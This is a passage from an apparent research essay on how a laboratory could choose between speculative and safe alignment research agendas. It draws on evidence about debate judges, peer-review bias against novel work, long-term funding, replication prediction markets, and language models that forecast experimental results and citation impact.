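The debater for B can point out that D has no results, no measure of progress and several steps that nobody knows how to carry out. The judge can confirm all of this by reading the proposal. The debater for D can reply that B will achieve little in the long run, but this is a forecast, which the judge can't check. A judge who gives more weight to claims she can check, as she usually should, will therefore tend to choose B whether or not it is better. Being the critic may also be an advantage in itself.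 In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic won almost every time until they limited the length of its critiques.

The way the laboratory words the question can add to the bias. Suppose one speculative project in 20 produces a benefit worth 30 and the others produce nothing, while every safe project produces a benefit worth 1. The speculative projects are worth 1.5 on average, so they are the better investment. But a judge who predicts that every speculative project will fail is right 95 per cent of the time, and would look excellent if the laboratory tested its judges by asking which projects would succeed.

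### Rewarding the part that can be measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a similar problem in the design of pay. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Teachers might then put more effort into basic skills and less into creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

In their model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into creative thinking. The school sees only a test result, t₁ plus a random error with variance σ², and pays a fixed wage plus α for each point. Let B be the benefit to the school, C the cost of effort to the teacher, and r the teacher's aversion to risk. Subscripts mark derivatives, so B₁ is the benefit of slightly more effort on basic skills, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. If the best arrangement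 has the teacher doing some of both, the best rate of pay is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on creative thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. With B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2 and no random error, α should be 1 if the tasks don't compete, 0.2 if the ratio is 0.4, and −0.2 if the ratio is 0.6. A negative α means the school should penalise high test scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best if both tasks draw on the same limited attention and the unmeasured one is essential.

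An AI system rewarded for winning debates about its research proposals has an incentive like that of the teacher paid for test scores. It gains by pursuing strengths a debater can demonstrate, such as early results and a clear metric, and has less reason to consider whether the question matters. The analogy isn't exact, because a judge, unlike a test, can give some credit for value that nobody can measure. The fixed wage also works only if people do some good work without extra pay. Many teachers do, but a model might still not do good speculative research after its developer stopped rewarding work that is easy to demonstrate.

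### How reviewers score novel proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease to 142 researchers at a US medical school. Each researcher scored the likely impact of 15 proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about 0.9 points lower than the most distant reviewers did. Because the assignment was random, this difference comes from the reviewers, not the proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts notice more flaws but not correspondingly more merits.

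This could distort a choice between agendas A and B if the judge specialises in one of them. Debate might reduce the distortion, since an AI critic can know both fields well and look equally hard for flaws in each.

Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by taking the standard subject terms a librarian had given it and counting how many pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. Some novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored clearly lower. This is a correlation, since nobody can assign novelty at random, but it held after adjusting for the subject, the author's record and the proposal's length. Boudreau and colleagues did not measure how good the proposals were, and they could not rule out that very novel work has lower expected value, in which case the reviewers were right to mark it down.

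Citation data suggest that a reviewer could be right that a paper will have little impact within three years and still miss that it will later become famous. Wang and colleagues traced the citations of more than a million papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more credit for less likely combinations. Novel papers were more likely to become big hits, but this advantage took many years to appear. The data cover only published papers, and many novel projects never lead to one, so a novel proposal has worse prospects than these figures suggest.

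### Whether criticism outweighs praise

Judges may also respond more strongly to criticism than to praise. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals in two medical research competitions. Most then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers. Compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Their written comments suggest that reviewers who saw lower scores went back to the proposal to look for weaknesses.

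The real gap may be smaller, because reviewers who had given very high scores could see only lower ones from others and had more room to lower their own. Among reviewers who had given middling scores, who could have seen either higher or lower ones, the changes were 0.63 and 0.56, a difference well within the margin of error. Adjusting for the original score widened the difference to 0.66 against 0.50.

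The size of the gap matters because an ambitious plan often has more merits and more flaws than a cautious one. If a cautious agenda has two merits and one flaw, and an ambitious one has six merits and four flaws, their net scores are 1 and 2 when merits and flaws count equally, so the ambitious agenda wins. If a flaw counts 1.7 times as much as a merit (0.76/0.45), the scores become 0.3 and −0.8, and the cautious agenda wins. If a flaw counts only 1.1 times as much (0.63/0.56), the ambitious agenda still wins. The experiment therefore leaves unclear whether the bias is large enough to change such a choice. Lane and colleagues also did not measure how risky the proposals were or how the research turned out. Their reviewers saw only scores, whereas a judge in a debate also hears a defence.

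### What happens when funders wait longer

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail, and advised him to drop it. He spent most of the money on it anyway. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of a Nobel prize in 2007.

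Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) but recognise that it may not be typical. For broader evidence, they studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once and lets them change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically last three to five years, fund a defined project and are hard to renew after a failure. Azoulay and colleagues compared 69 HHMI scientists with 348 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom relied on NIH funding.

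Their preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent and of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in failures suggests they were taking more risks, and is hard to explain if HHMI had merely picked better scientists.

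The two groups produced similar numbers of papers for three years after the appointments, and the HHMI group pulled ahead only after four or five. A laboratory that debated agenda D every year would have no such evidence for D in the first three or four debates, even if D was going to succeed.

HHMI did not assign its funding at random, so its selection committee may have identified scientists who were already about to try something new. HHMI scientists also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded researchers. The study also cannot separate the effect of patience from that of freedom or good feedback, because HHMI provides all three. When HHMI scientists applied to the NIH, reviewers gave their applications worse scores than the comparison group's. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that NIH review discourages exploration, although they note that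 scientists with HHMI money may put less effort into their applications.

### Fewer topics

AI tools could narrow research before any judge sees a proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues mapped the papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together. Random batches of AI papers were spread 4.63 per cent less widely than batches of other papers. A major reason seems to be that AI is easiest to use where data are plentiful.

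This is only a modest association. Papers that used AI made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole very much. Most of them used older methods, such as programs that classify data, rather than language models that propose research. Still, the results show how a tool can benefit each scientist who uses it while drawing many of them to the same topics.

### Alignment research without a benchmark

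Benchmarks could have the same effect on alignment research that plentiful data have elsewhere. The automated researchers that have done best so far worked on problems with a score to improve, and Carlsmith would begin with research that people can check. That is a sensible order for handing work to AI systems, but the research that is easiest to check isn't necessarily the most important. A laboratory that chooses by debate might never move on to the rest, because each year agenda B would have more results to cite and agenda D would still have the same gaps.

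Agenda D may deserve to lose. Many conceptual projects produce nothing useful, and a laboratory that expects much stronger models within two years has good reason to prefer modest results it can use by then. The medical studies can't show how often reviewers wrongly reject novel work, because none of them followed the rejected proposals to see what they would have produced.

### Giving speculative research a chance

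The best-supported remedy is to commit to a project for longer. The evidence for this from HHMI comes from scientists' real careers, although patience was only one of the programme's features. A laboratory could fund agenda D for four years and agree not to reopen the debate before then unless the agenda clearly fails.

It could also keep a separate budget for speculative research. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. Agenda D would then compete with other theoretical projects rather than with B and its benchmark scores. The support for this is theoretical, and someone would still have to decide the size of each budget.

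Judging a whole portfolio helps because a critic can defeat speculative projects one at a time even when they make sense together. Ten independent projects that each have a 10 per cent chance of success have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If all ten depend on the same assumption, that chance could be as low as 10 per cent, so the debaters should argue about what the projects have in common. This argument also rests on probability. HHMI's scientists produced more hits and more failures, which is consistent with it, but HHMI chose them one by one, not as a portfolio.

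Some people propose "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer fund a project that the others dislike. If each of five reviewers has a one in five chance of loving a proposal, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will, but only a 6 per cent chance that a majority will. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) support part of this reasoning in *Choose Your Moments*, where they argue that agencies usually fund the proposals with the highest average scores and that novel ideas are less likely to score well with every reviewer. But Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about highly novel proposals than about others, and if all the reviewers dislike a proposal, none of them will use a ticket on it. Golden tickets would also fund bad ideas that one reviewer happens to love. They would add little if the judges were all copies of the same AI model.

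A partial lottery, like the one that Fang and colleagues suggested for the NIH, chooses at random among proposals that pass an initial review. It removes bias from the final choice but not from the initial review. If reviewers mark novel proposals down by half a standard deviation, only 9 per cent of them will reach the top fifth, compared with 20 per cent of equally good conventional ones. Letting the top half into the lottery would reduce the relative disadvantage, with 31 per cent of novel proposals qualifying compared with 50 per cent of conventional ones. Unlike the other remedies, a lottery also allocates money by chance, so a laboratory could enter its small projects and later compare judges' scores with results without the usual distortion from funding only the favourites.

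The cheapest change would be to ask the debaters a different question. If they argue about which agenda is more likely to succeed, D will lose. They could instead argue about how much each agenda would achieve if it succeeded, and what the laboratory would learn from trying it for a year. Imagine that agenda D costs 10 units of compute in total and is worth 40 if its central idea is right, which is 10 per cent likely. Funding all of it now loses 6 units on average, as a critic would correctly say. But if the first year costs 1 unit and shows whether the idea is right, the laboratory can stop when it is wrong, and the expected gain is

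0.1 × (40 − 9) − 1 = 2.1

The answer depends on how much the laboratory can learn in the first year. If half of all wrong ideas also look promising after a year, a promising result raises the chance that D's idea is right to only 18 per cent. The remaining work would then be worth about 7.3 units on average and cost 9, so the laboratory should not start. Asking about the value of information therefore helps speculative projects that can fail quickly, but is much less help to theoretical work that may show no clear sign of success or failure for years.

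## Markets and surveys that forecast which findings will replicate

When researchers repeat a published experiment with new participants, they usually know within months whether they have found the same effect. Several teams have asked experts to predict the results of such replications. Unlike most forecasts about research agendas, these predictions can be checked in time to be useful.

### How a replication market works

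Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on 44 psychology findings that other researchers were about to replicate. Later projects followed much the same procedure:

1. Participants, mostly academics, read about the original study and the planned replication. In a survey, they state the probability that each finding will replicate.
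2. Each participant receives $100 to trade with. A "yes" share in a finding pays $1 if the replication finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and nothing otherwise.
3. For two weeks, participants trade with a program called an automated market maker, which always offers to buy or sell. Each purchase of "yes" shares raises their price, and each sale lowers it.
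4. The final price serves as the forecast, so a price of 62 cents means a 62 per cent chance.
5. The organisers pay the traders about five months later, once the replications have results.

The market maker sets its prices by the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson invented. It uses the function

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b))

where qᵢ is the number of shares in outcome i that traders have bought, and b controls how strongly a trade moves the price. A trader pays the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. If q₁ counts the "yes" shares and q₂ the "no" shares, the price of "yes" is

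exp(q₁/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b))

Suppose b is 100, as in the psychology markets, and nobody has traded yet. The price is 50 per cent and C is 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. A trader who buys 50 "yes" shares raises C to 100 ln(e^0.5 + 1), or about 97.4. She pays the difference, about $28.10, and the price moves to about 62 per cent. If the finding replicates, her shares pay $50 and she gains $21.90. Otherwise she loses the $28.10.

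A trader who thinks a finding has a 70 per cent chance of replicating should keep buying until the price reaches 70 per cent, because until then each share costs less than she thinks it is worth. The rule rewards her for moving the price to the probability she believes, provided she has enough money and doesn't mind the risk. The organisers can lose at most 100 ln 2, or about $69, on each finding.

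Traders are paid according to what the replication finds, so they gain nothing from judge hacking, unlike debaters, whose reward depends on what the judge believes. This safeguard works only if somebody runs the replication.

### How often the forecasts were right

If we count a price above 50 per cent as a prediction of success, the psychology markets were right about 29 of the 41 completed replications (71 per cent). The average survey answer was right 58 per cent of the time. When Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to people who said they knew the topic well, the survey's accuracy fell to 50 per cent.

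Colin Camerer and colleagues ran similar markets for 18 economics experiments in 2016 and for 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. Eskil Forsell and colleagues ran them for 24 more psychology findings in 2019. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled all four projects, leaving out one of the original 41 findings because it had no usable survey answers. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for well-known studies of social psychology and decision making.

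| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| Psychology, 2019 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| The four projects above | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |
| Classic studies, 2026 | 28 | 57% | 64% | 64% |

The forecasts clearly beat guessing over the 103 pooled findings, but the evidence from single projects is weaker. Predicting success for all 18 economics experiments would have done as well as the market. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021) points out that the 2015 markets did not do significantly better than always betting on failure, which would have been right for 25 of the 41 replications.

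Forecasters were also too optimistic. The average price in the pooled data was 63 per cent, although only 49 per cent of the findings replicated. Low prices were therefore more informative than high ones. Of the 31 findings with a price below 50 per cent, 28 failed to replicate, but so did about a third of the findings with higher prices. Some of those failures may be false negatives, because two of the projects had limited power to detect effects smaller than the original ones.

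### The SCORE programme

The US defence research agency DARPA funded a much larger test called Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports on two teams that forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and markets. The other, repliCATS, had people discuss each claim in structured groups and then combined their estimates mathematically.

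Mody and colleagues checked the forecasts against 37 independent replications. The markets predicted 73 per cent of the outcomes correctly and the discussion groups 68 per cent, a difference of roughly two papers. Both figures are medians across several ways of calculating the forecasts. The Center for Open Science's announcement, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), gives 78 per cent for the markets and 76 per cent for the discussion groups, using the best-performing measure for each team. The market team had hoped to beat 80 per cent, according to its original call for forecasters, *Help forecast study replication in this social science*.

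SCORE's machine predictions were worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, found that none of SCORE's three AI systems, one of which was a market with bots as traders, could tell replicable claims from the rest. Statistical models had looked promising in an earlier study, *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019), where they reached 70 per cent accuracy on past replications, about as good as the markets.

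The Center for Open Science then opened a contest for automated methods of any kind. It scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25. The center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that all ten teams in the first round scored worse than 0.25 on 132 claims.

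The organisers gave the teams those outcomes to learn from, and in the second round all 15 teams beat the baseline of 0.25. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that median accuracy rose from 51 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the second. Feedback probably helped, although new teams had also joined. The third round used 41 claims from a different project, on health behaviour, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of 15 teams beat the baseline. The weaker results suggest that what the teams learned from one collection of studies only partly applied to the next, but 41 claims are too few to be sure.

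### What forecasters go by

The most useful cue is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If the original study measured the effect exactly and a second team repeats it with the same number of participants, that team has about a 50 per cent chance of a significant result when the original p-value was 0.05, and about 80 per cent when it was 0.005.

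In the pooled data, 74 per cent of the findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28 per cent of the others. A rule that predicts success for the first group and failure for the second would therefore have been right between 72 and 74 per cent of the time, as often as the markets were. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* also finds that such a rule performs nearly as well as markets and is much easier to use.

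Altmejd and colleagues found that effect size and sample size also help predict whether a finding will replicate, as does whether the claim is about a single cause or an interaction between two. Claims about interactions replicated less often.

Another cue is how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. From the market prices, Dreber and colleagues estimated that the typical hypothesis in their sample had only a 9 per cent chance of being true before anyone tested it. If a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a significant result raises this to

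0.09 × 0.8 / (0.09 × 0.8 + 0.91 × 0.05) ≈ 61%

A hypothesis that started at 50 per cent would end at 94 per cent. In a blog post about the paper (2015), Andrew Gelman objects to calling such hypotheses true or false, and says that the probability of one being true generally has no real meaning. His objection applies to the 9 per cent estimate but not to the forecasts, because a replication either meets the agreed criterion or does not.

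People without special training can also use plausibility to predict which findings will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged 27 findings and were right 59 per cent of the time. When they also learned how strong the original evidence was, they were right 67 per cent of the time, about as often as the experts in the pooled surveys. This suggests that much of the experts' success came from information anyone could have looked up, but the two groups judged different findings, so it doesn't show that expertise is worthless.

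### Whether trading or discussion improves on an average

The seven-point advantage of markets over surveys in the pooled data could be due to chance. Gordon and colleagues also compared the average distance between forecast and outcome, which was 0.384 for the markets and 0.423 for the average survey answer, a statistically significant difference. But most of that difference disappears if the forecast is instead the share of respondents who thought a finding would probably replicate, which gives an error of 0.39. The markets had an advantage mainly because their prices were closer to 0 or 1 than the average survey answer, as these shares also were.

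Most of the improvement from trading also comes early, with about 65 per cent of the total reduction in error occurring within the first hour. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the organisers set the opening price from the original p-value. The opening prices were right 76 per cent of the time and the final prices 69 per cent, so trading may have made the forecasts slightly worse, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

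Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that markets are worth their extra cost. But they caution that people in all these projects answered the survey before trading in a market, and preparing to trade may have made their answers better than those of an ordinary survey.

There is less evidence on whether discussion helps. The repliCATS groups did about as well as the markets, but that comparison doesn't show how they would have done without discussion. In peer review, analysts could compare panel scores from before and after a meeting, and the meeting made the scores little more reliable.

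Simply averaging forecasts makes them much more accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes under 15 different incentives. The experts had to predict how many points people would score, not just whether an incentive would work. Their average forecast came close to the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts. Professors with more citations or higher rank did no better than others.

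But averaging leaves shared mistakes untouched. Many of the experts expected that a very small payment would discourage people, and it made them work harder. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is ρ = 0.3, averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical error to 61 per cent of one forecaster's, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 55 per cent. A laboratory that polls a hundred copies of one AI model would gain even less if the copies' errors are more strongly correlated than that.

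Debate could help here if a debater exposed the shared mistake, and replications could test whether it does. Two models would argue over whether a finding will replicate, and an experimenter would compare the judges' forecasts with a poll and with the p-value rule. If the rule is right 73 per cent of the time, showing that debate reaches 80 per cent would take about 297 findings by the usual statistical standard. SCORE's teams replicated 274 claims from 164 papers, so a test of roughly that size is feasible, provided the debating models have not already read the results.

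### What does not carry over to research agendas

A replication market doesn't measure a finding's importance. An experiment showing that people remember a list of ten words better than a list of a hundred would almost certainly replicate, but psychologists would learn nothing from it. A laboratory that chose research by its chance of replicating would favour hypotheses that already seemed plausible, which would add to the bias towards safe projects. Replicability also isn't a good guide to other kinds of reliability. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

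Traders in the markets also bet on yes-or-no questions with a criterion that everyone knew in advance. The choice of criterion matters a lot. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) applied thirteen measures of success to SCORE's replications and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. Research agendas have no agreed measure of success. In *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science*, Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009) note that markets work best when someone can settle the question objectively at a set time, whereas scientists usually reach a consensus about a theory gradually. Traders could bet on whether agenda A's tools will detect a planted deception by next December, but that result would be only one proxy for the agenda's success.

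Forecasters of replications can see the original study, and its p-value accounts for much of their accuracy. They may do much worse when there is no finished study to look at. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* describes markets on 22 hypotheses that researchers were about to test in new experiments. Neither the markets nor the surveys predicted the results well. With only 39 traders and 22 hypotheses, this is weak evidence, and DellaVigna and Pope's experts did succeed with new experiments, though they already knew the results of three other incentives in the same task. A researcher comparing agendas A and B has no such benchmark for work that will take years, and if the laboratory funds only B, nobody can settle a bet on what A would have achieved.

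## Language models predicting experimental results and the success of ideas

People who forecast replications can base their forecasts on a finished study. Language models can also forecast the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, and for far more proposals than a panel of experts could read. A laboratory considering agenda B could ask a model whether a planned experiment will reduce deception, whether other researchers will build on the work, or whether the laboratory should pursue it next. The laboratory can check the first answer by running the experiment and can partly check the second from citations and awards, though often only years later. It has no comparable way to check the third, so a model's choice of direction is the hardest to evaluate.

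### From altered abstracts to competing ideas

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) introduced an early test, BrainBench, built from neuroscience journal abstracts. Each question pairs a real abstract with a copy altered to report different findings, and the model's answer is the version with lower perplexity under that model. Language models were more accurate than neuroscientists, and their accuracy was higher when they were more confident.

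*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, a benchmark for predicting neuroscience results. Models therefore don't need to reason as a scientist would to make such predictions. Statistical patterns in the literature may be enough, and a debater could not easily turn those patterns into an argument.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 measured effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that the correlation was similar for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read, but low for field experiments and for differences between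 demographic groups.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to the decisions a laboratory makes. Given two competing ideas from an AI conference paper, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, a language model had to predict which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs, with a tool for searching older papers, was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs.

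The model saw each pair of ideas in both orders and got credit only if it picked the better idea both times. Guessing independently each time would score 25 per cent on average, while picking one idea at random and keeping that choice in both orders would score 50 per cent. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent. Wen, Si and colleagues call such results no better than random guessing, but that is true only for the second kind of guessing.

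To keep answers from leaking, Wen, Si and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in each test pair appeared after the model's training data ended in June 2024, limited the search tool to earlier papers, and left results out of the descriptions. Authors usually publish methods that beat the older ones they compare them with, so a model could score well by favouring the newer idea, but this model did about as well when the older idea won. The team also tested 289 shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as preferring specialised ideas. Accuracy averaged 81 per cent when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69 per cent when it did not, so the model probably relies partly on such features.

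The comparison with people is less conclusive. Wen, Si and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and had about five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority judged 22 pairs correctly (48.9 per cent), and the model judged 29 correctly (64.4 per cent). The seven-pair gap could be due to chance, and the researchers spent only nine minutes on each judgement.

A final test used unpublished ideas that researchers had spent about 103 hours each carrying out. The model judged 21 of 33 pairs correctly, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve. This result is encouraging but weak evidence that the model can assess new ideas.

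### Predictions without good reasons

Debaters need reasons as well as predictions. When Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48 per cent. They suspect the model learned little because it had to learn from its own poor reasoning.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tested whether language models can predict which of two research ideas will do better, using 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model trained to give only the answer was right 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. Versions that also gave reasons were right about 71 per cent of the time.

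Most of this advantage disappeared on 705 pairs from 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry. The best small model scored 49.1 per cent on these pairs and GPT-5 scored 46 per cent. Both did better than guessing each answer at random, which would again score 25 per cent, but a laboratory could not assume that a predictor trained on one kind of research would be as good on another.

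The version that did best on these pairs also did best on the test set that Wen, Si and colleagues built, scoring 67.5 per cent. Yet its reasons were often superficial. For example, it would prefer an idea for being "more recent" when the description contained no date. A debater could thus cite an accurate prediction with a bad explanation, and if the opponent refuted the explanation, the judge might wrongly dismiss the prediction too.

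### How large an effect to expect

A laboratory choosing between experiments also needs to know how much each might achieve. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models a program's current code, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The analysis covered 269 changes to solutions for eight past machine-learning competitions.

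The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82 per cent of the time. Its R², the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, was 0.49, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.7. By the earlier calculation, if a laboratory used predictions this accurate to choose the most promising of 20 projects, its choice would on average be 0.7 × 1.87 = 1.31 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for a proxy with a correlation of 0.3.

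The real benefit would probably be smaller. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to worsen the score, so their collection varied more than a list of proposals all meant to improve it. If predictions for such a list varied only 60 per cent as much, the correlation, corrected for range restriction, would fall from 0.7 to about 0.51. Accuracy also differed greatly between tasks, with GPT-6 Astra's R² at 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

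Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. When the real change was 2 standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. But any imperfect forecaster who hedges sensibly will underestimate the extremes. The overseer sees the prediction and has to guess the outcome, so she needs the line that runs the other way. Its slope is R² divided by the slope they report:

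0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

An overseer should expect only about 0.8 units of actual improvement for each extra unit that Claude Opus 5.5 predicts. The figure is between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other four models. She should therefore discount a large predicted gain, even though the models seem too cautious when one starts from the actual outcomes and looks back at the predictions.

The three models that had also written the ideas were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about others'. A laboratory would still have to check whether this holds for whole research agendas, where a model may have stronger preferences.

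Models can also forecast an experiment that has already begun. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave them the first fifth of a training run, with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. It measured skill as the reduction in error compared with assuming the last observed value never changes. On smooth loss curves, the best language model's skill was 0.66, barely better than the 0.62 of a method that only extends the curve. On the noisier rewards of reinforcement learning, the best language model's skill was 0.43 and the curve-extending method's was 0.13.

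Knowing about the experiment helped most when the early curve was uninformative. Zhao and colleagues trained a set of runs in which a code change took effect only after the first fifth of training. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly, while picking whichever run was ahead early on was right 46 per cent of the time. The pairs all came from one set of related runs, so they are much less informative than 36 independent tests. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail, which are the ones a laboratory would most like to stop.

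All these tests have a metric, and their results usually arrive quickly. They could help a laboratory choose which honesty-training method to try first under agenda B, but they do not show whether a model can predict whether honesty will carry over to tasks nobody can check.

### Training a model on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, aim at something broader. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. Their method has three steps:

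1. They collect about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper has many more citations than the other.
2. They train a model called Scientific Judge to predict the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. It writes out its reasoning and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. They train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up ideas to a given paper. It writes several ideas, Scientific Judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

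The last step resembles Co-Scientist's tournament, except that here the results directly train the model that proposes the ideas.

The most accurate version of Scientific Judge correctly picked the more cited paper in 82.7 per cent of 1,000 pairs, under the same two-order scoring. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent without this training, so general ability may be enough to reach most of this accuracy. Scientific Judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after the period its training pairs covered. But those papers had little time to collect citations, and novel work tends to look worst by citation count in this early period.

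### Quality or popularity

Citations depend partly on who wrote a paper and how fashionable its subject is. Tong and colleagues therefore tested Scientific Judge on 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. The smaller of the two models gained 19 points on ordinary pairs. It may have learned something about authors or topics that didn't help with the matched pairs, or the matched pairs may be harder.

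These controls rule out the crudest explanations, but not the possibility that Scientific Judge favours whatever attracts attention. A scientist may write two papers on the same topic and get more citations for the one with the catchier method. Scientific Judge also predicted which papers would score higher with conference reviewers (88.5 per cent) and which would get more attention online (86.3 per cent). Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned a general sense of scientific value, but one would also expect these results if it had learned what people find appealing.

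*SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 215,928 pairs covering 19 fields and seven kinds of impact, including citations, awards, patents, media attention and downloads. Pairs for citations contain papers from the same year, and pairs for best-paper awards at computer-science conferences contain papers from the same venue. A Nobel-winning paper is paired with another by the same scientist, so a model can't identify the winning paper from the author's fame. A small model trained on all seven kinds of impact performed best on average among the models tested.

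Awards are useful to add because a committee has to judge the work, although it may also follow fashion. The matching doesn't remove hindsight, because the citation pairs date from 2001 to 2020 and a model's training data may include a famous paper's later success. The tests by Tong and colleagues on 2025 papers are less prone to this problem, but they measure impact over a shorter period.

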